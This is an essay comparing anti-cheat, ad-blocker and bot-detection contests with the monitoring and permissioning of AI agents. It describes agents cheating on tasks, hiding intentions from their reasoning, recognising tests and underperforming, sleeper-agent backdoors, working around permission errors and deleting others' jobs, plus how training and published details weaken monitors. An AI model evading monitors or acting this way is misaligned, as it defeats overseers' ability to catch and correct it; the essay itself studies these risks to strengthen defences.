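Secrecy is hardest on players banned by mistake, because they cannot point to the harmless program that caused the ban if nobody tells them which one it was. Valve accepts no appeals, although it removes bans it finds to be wrong. A problem with updated game files once led VAC to ban more than 12,000 innocent players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, according to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*. Valve reversed the bans and gave the players free copies of another game. In January 2026 it reversed a smaller set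 of mistaken bans in Counter-Strike 2, according to PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026).

Riot's record looks better. For League of Legends, mirageofpenguins put mistaken bans below 1 in 10,000, which would be fewer than 18 of the first 175,000. The wrongly banned players got their accounts back in less than 72 hours on average. But the rate counts only bans that Riot reversed, so it leaves out any innocent player who failed to convince the company.

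### Lists that publishers can read

Ad blockers that use public filter lists cannot keep evaders uncertain in this way. A publisher can download EasyList, test a page against it before anyone visits, and read each new rule as soon as it comes out. The publisher doesn't have to wait for its advertising revenue to fall to notice a change, so what Facebook calls the Defense phase can shrink to almost nothing.

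Publishing the list also lets volunteers add rules and website owners find the rule that broke their site. Rules break sites fairly often. Digiday reported that within six months, changes to EasyList had disabled the buy buttons on one shopping site and the video player on Animal Planet's site, and disrupted navigation on Fandom. With a secret list, the owners might have spent days looking for a fault in their own code.

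Openness also helps ad-blocker developers learn from each other. Modras of Ghostery told Engadget that YouTube's campaign had inadvertently improved ad blockers, because the techniques developed to counter it also worked against other advertising systems. Outside engineers can't see how VAC works, so Valve doesn't get this kind of help from them.

### Who notices, and when

Public lists still take a long time to correct. *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared nine years of changes to EasyList with the errors users reported. Half of the false positives, where the list blocked something that was not an ad, went undetected for more than a month.

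Contests over popular sites move much faster. In 2016, Adblock Plus had a rule for Facebook's disguised ads within days. In late 2023, ad blockers needed new rules for YouTube at least daily, and uBlock Origin users saw YouTube's warnings only briefly, after YouTube made a change and before uBlock Origin responded. For a time, Ghostery kept working on YouTube in Microsoft Edge while it failed in other browsers, and its Edge downloads rose by 30 percent.

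The difference is probably due to how quickly people notice the problem. Millions of viewers see an ad on YouTube and some complain within minutes, whereas a missing button on an obscure site looks like the site's fault. Monitors of AI agents will have the same uneven record if their owners rely on complaints. Employees will quickly report an agent that deletes their files, but may never notice one that weakens a security check.

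Once a detector's owner notices an evasion, the first response can be crude. AI Village recommends using a simple blocklist to reduce the damage while engineers retrain the detector. Getting a change approved can take longer than making it. Modras warned in 2023 that Chrome's new extension rules would force ad blockers to submit a full update for each change to their lists and wait between a few hours and a few weeks for Google's review. An AI company could create similar delays by requiring several teams to approve every change to a monitor.

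Evaders' response times also vary. Some cheats for The Finals returned two to seven days after a game update, while the early CAPTCHAs on well-defended sites lasted for years. Automation may speed up the slower contests. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, simulated a year in which a website changed its defence every month against a CAPTCHA solver that could retrain. In some months the change cut the solver's accuracy on the altered images to nearly zero, but accuracy recovered each time after retraining, to an average of 60 to 64 percent. The simulation used stored images and only one kind of change, whereas a real website could switch to another puzzle. Still, a defender who assumes that every change will work for several months, because people used to need that long to respond, could be badly wrong.

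Defenders can automate their side too, but evaders can mislead a detector that learns from their activity. Koorma describes a 2008 study at the University of California, Berkeley, in which malicious examples that made up 1 percent of the training data were enough to make a spam filter unusable. An AI developer that retrains its monitor on recent sessions should check where the labels came from. If an agent's persuasive explanations lead reviewers to dismiss real alarms, retraining on those decisions will teach the monitor not to flag similar behavior.

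### Tests against evaders that stand still

Developers test a detector before they rely on it, but the result depends heavily on whether the evader in the test can adapt. Carlini demonstrates this in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* with a defence that classified 92 percent of ordinary images correctly. When he ran its creators' own attack on a sample, accuracy rose to 100 percent. An attack is supposed to lower accuracy, so the rise should have suggested that the test was broken. But the creators had an explanation for it, and their paper appeared at a leading conference. When Carlini altered the attack slightly, accuracy fell to 5 percent.

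The first test showed only that the defence could stop one particular attack. An adaptive evader would have tried another. Carlini thinks testing against a determined attacker is useful even when nobody expects one, because this gives an estimate of the worst case. If someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, the failure is unlikely to happen by chance.

AI Village puts less weight on sophisticated attacks. It argues that most attackers lack the expertise for them and can usually find something easier, so hardening a model against known attacks can distract from making it more accurate. This seems right for a spam filter, whose owner mostly faces people looking for easy money. It is riskier advice for a company that monitors AI agents, because each new model may be better at sophisticated attacks than the one before.

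Anthropic's tests of its own monitor showed a gap like the one Carlini found. The monitor caught most of the standard simulated attacks, but almost none that used the METR tester's best strategy. The result on standard attacks fairly describes how the monitor handles an agent that isn't adapting to it, but only the result on the tester's attacks indicates what an adaptive agent could do.

A published recall figure would therefore mean more if the developer also explained how hard the attacker had tried, especially how many attempts it had and whether it learned the monitor's verdict after each one. An attacker that gets one attempt and no feedback is in the position of a spammer in 2004, while one that sees a thousand verdicts can run experiments. The developer should test under whichever condition is closest to how the agent will work in practice.

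### What an agent remembers

A cheat developer can compare this month's bans with last month's, but an AI agent usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so it may have no record of ever being caught by a monitor. The exceptions are agents whose software saves notes between sessions and groups of agents that can leave messages for each other in shared files.

An AI company therefore rarely faces Valve's choice between acting quickly and keeping its detector secret. If it ends the session at the first serious alarm, the agent can't compare one attempt with the next. If it blocks a single action and lets the agent continue, each refusal gives the agent feedback. The OpenAI agent that got an "Access is denied" error tried several workarounds within one session. A company could end any session after a few suspicious refusals, but it would sometimes throw away honest work, since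 honest agents run into permission errors all the time.

Training is a more serious way for information to reach an agent. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. If the developer reduces the reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm, training pushes the weights toward behavior that triggers fewer alarms, even if the model has no record of the alarms and no indication that the monitor exists.

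An agent can trigger fewer alarms by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. Suppose that on a hard task, honest work succeeds half the time and cheating always succeeds. An unflagged success earns one point, and a flagged attempt earns nothing.

| Behaviour | Success rate | Share flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Obvious cheating | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |
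| Subtle cheating | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |

Training with this reward discourages obvious cheating, as the developer intended. The model learns to work honestly if it never tries subtle cheating, but if it does so even occasionally, training will favour subtle cheating over honest work.

A penalty of more than four points for each flagged attempt would make subtle cheating earn less on average than honest work. But the model may then find a form of cheating that the monitor flags even less often. Once the monitor flags cheating no more often than honest work, raising the penalty can't make honesty the better choice, because it lowers the average score for honest work at least as much.

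On the web, evaders have to find ways around a defense themselves. Facebook called this the Mutate phase and wanted to make it as slow and expensive as possible. A developer that trains a model against its own monitor carries out this phase for the model, with far more attempts than a cheat developer could make.

### Penalties for what a model writes

In their 2025 study of cheating on programming tasks, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged. A small amount of this training could make the model both more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning but still cheated at a significant rate. The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought.

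A developer that counted cheating only when the model's reasoning mentioned it would have concluded that the penalty had worked. This is a strong reason to keep at least one measure of misconduct that does not use the chain of thought, such as hidden tests on programming tasks that fail if the agent has only made a bug appear fixed.

The penalty in that experiment applied to written reasoning, which a model can change without changing its actions. Penalties based on a monitor that reads only actions may be safer, because the model has to change its actions to avoid them. But the table above applies whatever the monitor reads, so the same problem should arise whenever some kinds of misconduct are hard to recognise. Models trained to match known features of human behaviour improved mainly on those features, as one would expect if training teaches a model to satisfy a particular detector.

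A developer that finds misconduct can often correct it without training against the monitor. It can fix the training task that rewarded cheating, or rewrite an instruction that encouraged it, as OpenAI did after some of its agents disguised their workarounds. These repairs are slower than adding a penalty, because someone has to work out why the agent misbehaved. But they leave the monitor as useful as before, so the developer can use it to check whether the repair worked.

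### Models that recognise tests

A model can also learn when a detector is watching. Aonzo and colleagues compare this with malware that checks whether it is running on an analyst's computer and, if it seems to be, crashes, stalls or imitates a harmless program. They think an AI agent could come to behave similarly if it works over many steps, can use its tools to examine its surroundings, and is selected or deployed in a way that rewards appearing safe.

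Many agents already meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to assess, but developers do test models before release and hold back or retrain those that behave badly. The agent only has to work out whether it is being tested, and it can combine many weak clues to do so. A file with an artificial name or a server that responds too quickly might mean little alone, but together they could be enough.

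The strongest evidence that a model can behave in this divided way comes from experiments on "sleeper agents". Researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a different year in the prompt, and the hidden behaviour survived standard testing and safety training. Because the researchers put the behaviour there deliberately, the experiments don't show how often it would arise by itself.

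A model that recognises a test could make a monitor look better in two ways. If the developer is measuring how often the model misbehaves, the model may behave well throughout, and the monitor will seem to have missed nothing. If the developer tells the model to attempt sabotage and measures how much the monitor catches, the model could deliberately make a poor attempt. Aonzo and colleagues cite studies in which models deliberately performed below their ability in controlled tests.

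One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Aonzo and colleagues suggest giving an agent tools that resemble those it will have in real use, while blocking any action that cannot be undone, and comparing its behaviour in that setting with its behaviour in standard tests. A large difference would be a warning sign. They also recommend watching for agents that repeatedly examine their surroundings for signs of a test. This will produce false alarms, because a careful engineer also checks which machine a program is running on before changing anything.

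Making real use look more like a test may be easier than making a test look like real use. Analysts study malware on virtual machines (simulated computers), but many businesses now run their ordinary software on them too, so malware that stayed inactive on every virtual machine would spare many of its intended victims. Similarly, if a developer regularly places harmless tests in an agent's ordinary work, an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will have to behave well most of the time. It could still wait for an opportunity too important to be a test, but it would have less reason to take smaller ones, which are much more common.

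Developers should also be careful about training on their tests. A model trained repeatedly on the same fictional company and employees may learn to behave well only there. Its test results would then improve, but the developer would have less reason to trust them.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

A monitor measures misconduct more reliably if it plays no part in training. Because its alarms don't affect the reward, training doesn't directly favour misconduct that the monitor misses over misconduct that it catches. Models may still become better at hiding misconduct as they become more capable in general.

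Some developers want an automatic safeguard during training as well. Anthropic used a modified version of its classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, so that models would not learn to evade the original. How well this works depends on how different the two versions are, because a model that learns to evade the training version may also evade the original if both rely on the same clues. The developer can check this by comparing the two versions' recall before and after training.

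A monitor can also influence training indirectly. Suppose a developer has two candidate versions of a model and plans to release the one with fewer alarms. The first misbehaves in 100 test sessions, and the monitor flags 80 of them. The second misbehaves in 150, and the monitor flags 60. The developer would choose the second, which misbehaves more often and hides it better. Choosing between a few versions rewards evading the monitor, as millions of training attempts do, but much more weakly.

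For protection, developers can keep another monitor in reserve and use it only for a final check, but it loses some of its independence each time they act on its results. If it finds a problem, they change the training and check again, and after 20 rounds the final model will be one that happened to satisfy the reserve monitor. Developers could limit the number of checks or replace the reserve monitor from time to time.

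A developer should still act on what its monitors find, because an alarm about real misconduct points to something that needs fixing. But it is dangerous to treat the alarm's disappearance as proof that the problem is gone.

### What later models can read

Even if a company keeps a monitor out of its training rewards, descriptions of the monitor can end up in the training data, much of which comes from the web. OpenAI has published the order of its automated layers, and Anthropic has published how much of its traffic it samples. News reports and research papers repeat such details. A later model could learn them in training, and an agent with a browser could look them up.

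It is unclear how much this would help an agent. In Anthropic's test, the model that wrote the attacks rarely succeeded, even with some information about the best strategy against the company's monitor. A more capable model might use the same information better, and might also work out much of what the developer had tried to keep secret.

Developers can leave these descriptions out of their own training data, but a filter that removes the original report may miss a summary in a forum post. They also cannot control what other companies train on. Withholding a detail from publication is a more reliable way to keep it from later models, which is why Anthropic left known weaknesses out of its public report.

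If companies keep too much secret, outsiders cannot judge whether a monitor works. Valve could ask players to trust it because most of them risked, at worst, a spoiled match or a wrongful ban. The public has more at stake in whether an AI company can control its agents. Companies could publish the figures that GovAI requests, such as how often a simulated attack reaches a human reviewer, because these reveal little about how to avoid the monitor. They could show the monitor's exact instructions and known weaknesses only to auditors who agree to keep them private.

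Some details are also safer to publish than others. Facebook's phishers could reword a message in minutes once they knew that a filter was reading it, but learning that Facebook looked at network addresses did not give them new addresses. An agent that knows its monitor searches for suspicious phrases can avoid those phrases, but one that knows the company records every outside connection still needs a connection to send a password out.

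A developer can measure how much its monitor depends on secrecy by having a test agent attempt simulated misconduct in three tests. The agent gets no information about the monitor in the first, everything the company has published about it in the second, and the confidential details as well in the third. If the monitor's recall falls sharply only in the third test, the secrets are worth protecting, and the company should plan for a leak.

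## Permissions, identity and withheld information in place of detection

An agent with no connection to the outside world can't send a password out, however much it knows about its monitor. Defences like this remove opportunities for misconduct, so a detector has less to catch. According to Riot Games' *VALORANT Anti-Cheat*, the company first tries to prevent as many cheats as it can, then tries to detect the ones it can't prevent.

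### Positions the server holds back

A wallhack can show a cheater hidden opponents because the game has already sent their positions to the cheater's machine. In League of Legends, Riot's server withholds an opponent's position until the player's screen needs to show it. Paul Chamberlain built a similar system for Valorant when he led its anti-cheat work. He explains in *Demolishing Wallhacks with VALORANT's Fog of War* that before each update, normally 128 times a second, the server checks which opponents each player could see and sends nothing about the others.

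His first version drew a line from the player's viewpoint to the centre of the opponent's body. It failed whenever a door hid the middle of the body but not an arm, so opponents seemed to appear from nowhere. Drawing ten lines gave better results, but the server needed twice as long for each update. The final version divides the map into small blocks and works out in advance which blocks have a view of which others, so the server only has to look up the answer during a match. This takes less than 2 percent of the server's time, down from 50 percent in the first prototype.

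The server has to send some positions slightly early because messages take time to arrive. It does this by treating a moving opponent as larger than they are, adding the distance they could cover in slightly more than the expected delay. If an opponent runs at five metres a second and the server looks 100 milliseconds ahead, a wallhack can reveal the opponent half a metre before they come round the corner. The table of blocks also exposes some hidden opponents, because it counts two blocks as visible to each other if any part of one can be seen from any part of the other. Riot accepts these leaks because otherwise opponents would appear too late for honest players.

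Other leaks are mistakes. The sound of one character's ability kept looping, too quietly to hear, so the server kept revealing that character's position. Chamberlain noticed because he was recording how long each character's position was available to opponents. He had also written his own wallhacks to test the system, and automated tests check it in every new version of the game.

Chamberlain reports that the system drastically reduces how long positions are exposed, though he gives no figure. It doesn't stop aimbots, which only need opponents the player can already see. It also can't protect information that the server sends but the player's machine is supposed to hide. PC Gamer's *Valorant's war against cheaters escalates as aimbots and wallhacks appear* reported that a streamer in the game's closed test had used a graphical trick to see through clouds that should have been opaque.

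### Secrets an agent can use but not read

An AI developer can withhold passwords from an agent in much the same way. The agent asks a separate program to log in, and that program adds the password after the request has left the agent. Similarly, Meta told users of Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026, that their passwords and payment details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

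An agent that never receives a password can't reveal it, even if a malicious web page tricks it into trying. But the agent may still be able to use the account it protects, so someone who deceives a shopping agent may get it to buy the wrong thing even if they don't learn the customer's card number.

The developer also has Riot's timing problem. A coding agent that can't see the customer database may misunderstand a bug that occurs only with real customer data. The developer therefore grants access when the task needs it, and somebody has to remember to revoke it afterwards. A permission that outlasts its task is like the looping sound. Developers could borrow Chamberlain's measurement and compare how long each agent can read each secret with how long it needs to.

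Starting early helps. Chamberlain credits much of the system's success to Riot beginning security work before the rest of the game was finished, which let other engineers build their features around it. Many companies have done the reverse with agents, giving them an employee's full access and looking for things to remove afterwards.

### Consoles and secure start-up

Some data has to be on the player's machine, so a company may want assurance about the software there. One form of assurance is attestation, a signed statement from trusted hardware or software that a device is running unmodified code. Games consoles come closest to making attestation routine, because the manufacturer controls the hardware and the console runs only software the manufacturer has signed.

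With Secure Boot, the built-in software that starts a PC checks the signature on each piece of start-up software before running it. A security chip can also record a digest of each piece, a short number that changes if the code does. The chip signs the record with a key that the owner can't extract, and a remote server can compare the record with the expected values. Riot has required Secure Boot for Valorant on Windows 11 since 2021, and EA required it for Battlefield 6 in 2025, mainly to stop cheats that start before the anti-cheat software does.

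The Secure Boot requirement has not ended cheating in either game, although there might have been more without it. Battlefield 6's technical director conceded before the game's release that the requirement would prevent some people from playing. These were people with older computers or different operating systems who had done nothing wrong.

Attestation also depends on the signing key staying secret and on the system that produces the statement working correctly. In 2010 researchers worked out the private key that Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software, and the console could no longer distinguish Sony's programs from others signed with that key. In December 2025 Riot disclosed that some motherboards from several large manufacturers had reported a memory protection as active at start-up when it wasn't fully working. The flaw was in the manufacturers' own software, so even machines that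 nobody had modified gave incorrect reports.

Even on a console that runs only approved code, a player can cheat by plugging in a device that adjusts the controller's signals. Checking the code leaves an even larger gap with an AI model. Attestation could show a customer that a developer is running the model and monitor it promised, or show the developer that a customer hasn't removed the monitor. It can't show that the model behaves well, because a model that learned to misbehave in training would still pass as unmodified.

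### Google's proposal for browsers

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would bring attestation to the web. A website would ask the browser for a token, and the browser would pass the request to an attester, such as the maker of the operating system. The attester would sign a token stating whether the device and browser were genuine. The website would check the signature and decide how to respond. The engineers hoped this would help websites recognise bots, fake advertising traffic and cheating in browser games with less need to track people.

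Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi, which all make competing browsers, opposed the proposal. Their main objection was that if websites started to require a token, the attesters would decide which browsers people could use. Without such a requirement, anyone can write a browser that follows the web's published standards, and people can change their own browsers as they like. Google, which makes Chrome and Android and sells advertising, would have been one of the most important attesters. The engineers wrote that they didn't intend to interfere with extensions, but critics saw nothing to prevent a later version from treating a browser with an ad blocker as modified.

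The engineers had anticipated part of this and considered having attesters withhold the token from a small share of genuine devices, so that no website could require one without turning away real customers. If the share were 5 percent, a shop that refused everyone without a token would lose 5 percent of its honest visitors. But a bot without a token would then look like one of those visitors, so the safeguard would weaken the barrier against bots as much as it protected users. Tokens would still have helped websites estimate how much of their traffic was automated.

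Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower one for media embedded in Android apps. An AI developer that wants attestation inside its own data centre is unlikely to face the same resistance, because it owns the machines. Customers might well object if a developer demanded attestation from their computers.

### From key to verified request

Web Bot Auth, the emerging standard for signing an agent's requests, asks for much less and leaves the visitor's machine alone. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It works like this:

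1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, it includes that web address and signs part of the request with the private key. The signed part has to include the website's name or the full address of the page, so that nobody can reuse the signature on a different website.
3. The website fetches the public key from the operator's address, or uses a copy it already has.
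4. It checks the signature against the key. If they match, the website knows that somebody with the operator's private key signed the request.
5. The website applies whatever rule it has for that operator, which may be to admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

The address identifies the operator, so the operator can replace an old key without losing its reputation. Anyone who intercepts a request could still resend it, but only until the signature expires.

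Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. They note that a valid signature doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it is doing. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary scripted program can use an agent's credentials, so a website can't be sure an AI model is behind the signature.

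### Who identifies themselves

Cloudflare has supported Web Bot Auth since June 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Akamai, which also sells bot detection, supports it too but expects adoption to take time and money on all sides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed 30 prominent agents and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. It found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

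The security firm DataDome, which sells protection against the problem it is measuring, gives a similar figure. It reports in *The Agentic Threats & Industry Trends Defining 2026 (So Far)* (2026) that 80 percent of AI agents don't identify themselves properly, meaning that they state a name anyone could copy, with no signature or published list of network addresses to back it up. This standard is stricter than disclosure, so many of these agents may be open about what they are.

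DataDome also visited about 700,000 websites while falsely identifying itself as ChatGPT, and 79.7 percent let it in. It concludes that most websites can't tell a real agent from an impostor. Some of these sites probably admit every visitor, so the false name made no difference there. Outside this test, impersonation seems to be common in total but fairly rare as a share of requests. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from one of Meta's crawlers, but even for Perplexity's crawler, which had the highest rate, only about 2.4 percent of the requests in its name were false.

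Signatures should work well against impersonation, but they are less useful when somebody else is directing a genuine agent. DataDome describes attacks on websites that came from Meta's and OpenAI's real network addresses and were correctly labelled, because outsiders had got the companies' systems to send them. A website that trusted requests from those companies would have let the attacks through.

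### Losing a good name

Cloudflare tries to give bot operators a reason to behave. To count as "Verified", a bot has to declare itself honestly and not abuse the trust it gets. Lee and Elmore write that Cloudflare will withdraw the status from bots that abuse that trust. The Next Web reported that Cloudflare considers this a strong deterrent because so many websites use its network.

The threat should work on a search engine, which has one well-known name and needs access to nearly every website. It should work poorly on an operator that can start again under a new name, unless websites treat unfamiliar names with suspicion. Overwatch 2's phone-number rule addresses the same problem.

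Agents that identify themselves can also lose access to websites. Since September 15, Cloudflare's default setting for new websites has blocked agents from pages with advertisements but still let search engines in. This makes it easy to block an agent that declares itself, while one that passes for a person gets in. Declared identity can replace detection only where websites treat agents that declare themselves better than agents that hide, and websites often don't treat shopping agents this way.

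The objection about gatekeeping follows from this. Meunier and Major's protocol needs no central authority, since any operator can publish a key. It also has no mechanism for websites to share opinions about an agent. But whoever keeps the lists of trusted names and chooses the defaults holds the power. Cloudflare does both for a large part of the web, so if it mistakenly classed a small developer's agent as abusive, the agent would lose access to many websites at once.

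The proposals that go beyond Web Bot Auth are also more open to a privacy objection. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) would have an agent declare its name, its intentions and the user it represents. Akamai sees an advantage in tokens that identify the person behind an agent, because a website could then block one abusive user without blocking the agent's other users. That is a good reason, but Akamai also suggests that websites could use the information to contact those people and win back their business. Someone who sends an agent to compare prices may not want every shop it visits to contact them.

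### Amazon and the undeclared shoppers

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns an AI agent that could have identified itself but didn't. The agent is an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that shops for users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes Amazon's accusation that the assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents weren't welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

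Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A district court ordered Perplexity's assistant off Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On August 4 the appeals court lifted the order. The law punishes whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's site, with the assistant as a tool. It mattered that the requests came from the user's own browser and that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court refused to reconsider in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

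The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray note that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a shop from its developer's servers, and that websites can still enforce their terms of service as contracts. Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had begun blocking Meta's Muse assistant the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as reasons for the block.

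Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show people more advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Both companies could be right. A shop has a fair claim to know when software is placing an order, but once it knows, it can refuse the order for any reason, including to keep out a competitor. Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity on appeal in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), and Mozilla did the same by joining the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

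Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, yet Amazon blocked it, so Amazon must have recognised it in some other way. Sites on the open web still need detection for visitors that don't declare their identity. A company has more control over its own agents, because it can configure its internal systems to refuse any request without a valid signature.

### Signed records of what agents did

Inside a company, signatures are most useful for working out afterwards which agent did what. If ten agents all work under one employee's account, a log of deleted files will contain only the employee's name. If each agent has its own key, the log can identify the agent, and the company can withdraw that agent's access without stopping the other nine. When one agent starts another, the log should also record which agent gave the order. Such a record would have been useful to Anthropic after one of its agents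 deleted other people's jobs.

The record is useful only if its signatures and entries can be trusted. An agent shouldn't hold its own signing key, because another agent could steal the key and sign in its name. A separate program can instead sign each request as it leaves. The system that carries out an action should write the log entry, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out.

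Such a log shows only what an agent did. It can establish that a particular agent deleted a file at noon, but the reviewer still has to work out whether the deletion was part of the job.

### Permissions and the people who grant them

The most direct way to reduce the need for detection is to limit what an agent can do. An agent that fixes bugs may need to read the code, run the tests and propose a change, but someone else can publish it. Something outside the model has to enforce such limits, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends. An instruction is not enough, and an agent may respond even to a real barrier by looking for a way around it, as one did at OpenAI.

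Combinations of permissions can matter more than single ones. In October 2025 Meta advised developers that an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: exposure to material from untrusted sources, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent with all three could read a malicious email and send private files to the sender. The rule is easy to apply, but it excludes much useful work, such as answering a person's email, which requires all three properties.

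The usual answer in such cases is to ask a person first. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of its permission requests. That rate could come from either careful or careless users, because if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 percent. To check whether users read the requests, a company could occasionally insert a harmless one that anyone who read it would refuse.

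The evidence is clearer that people stop checking individual actions as they get used to an agent. Another Anthropic study, published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that goes wrong slowly, but stepping in is too late once a single command has deleted a database.

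People may review permission requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections, permission requests fell by 84 percent in internal use. The sandbox enforces those limits automatically, so they still hold when the person reviewing requests is tired.

Anthropic also lets users have a classifier make approval decisions for them. In the company's own test, the classifier missed 17 percent of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Users who would otherwise have turned off approval prompts are safer with the classifier, but it is a detector, so it brings back the problem that approvals were supposed to avoid.

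### Misuse of what the agent may do

A permission system can't prevent an agent from doing harm through the actions it allows. An agent that writes code can introduce a flaw, and an agent that answers customers can mislead them. Narrower permissions reduce the number of actions an agent can misuse, but it must keep the ones its job requires.

Permissions can limit how much goes wrong before somebody notices. Suppose a customer service agent may grant refunds of up to $50. If it grants 1,000 improper $50 refunds a day, the company loses $50,000 a day, even though each refund is within the limit. If the company also caps the agent's total refunds at $2,000 a day, and its monitor takes five days to detect the pattern, the loss can't exceed $10,000. The company could halve that maximum by halving the cap, which would delay some honest customers' refunds, or by detecting the pattern in half the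 time.
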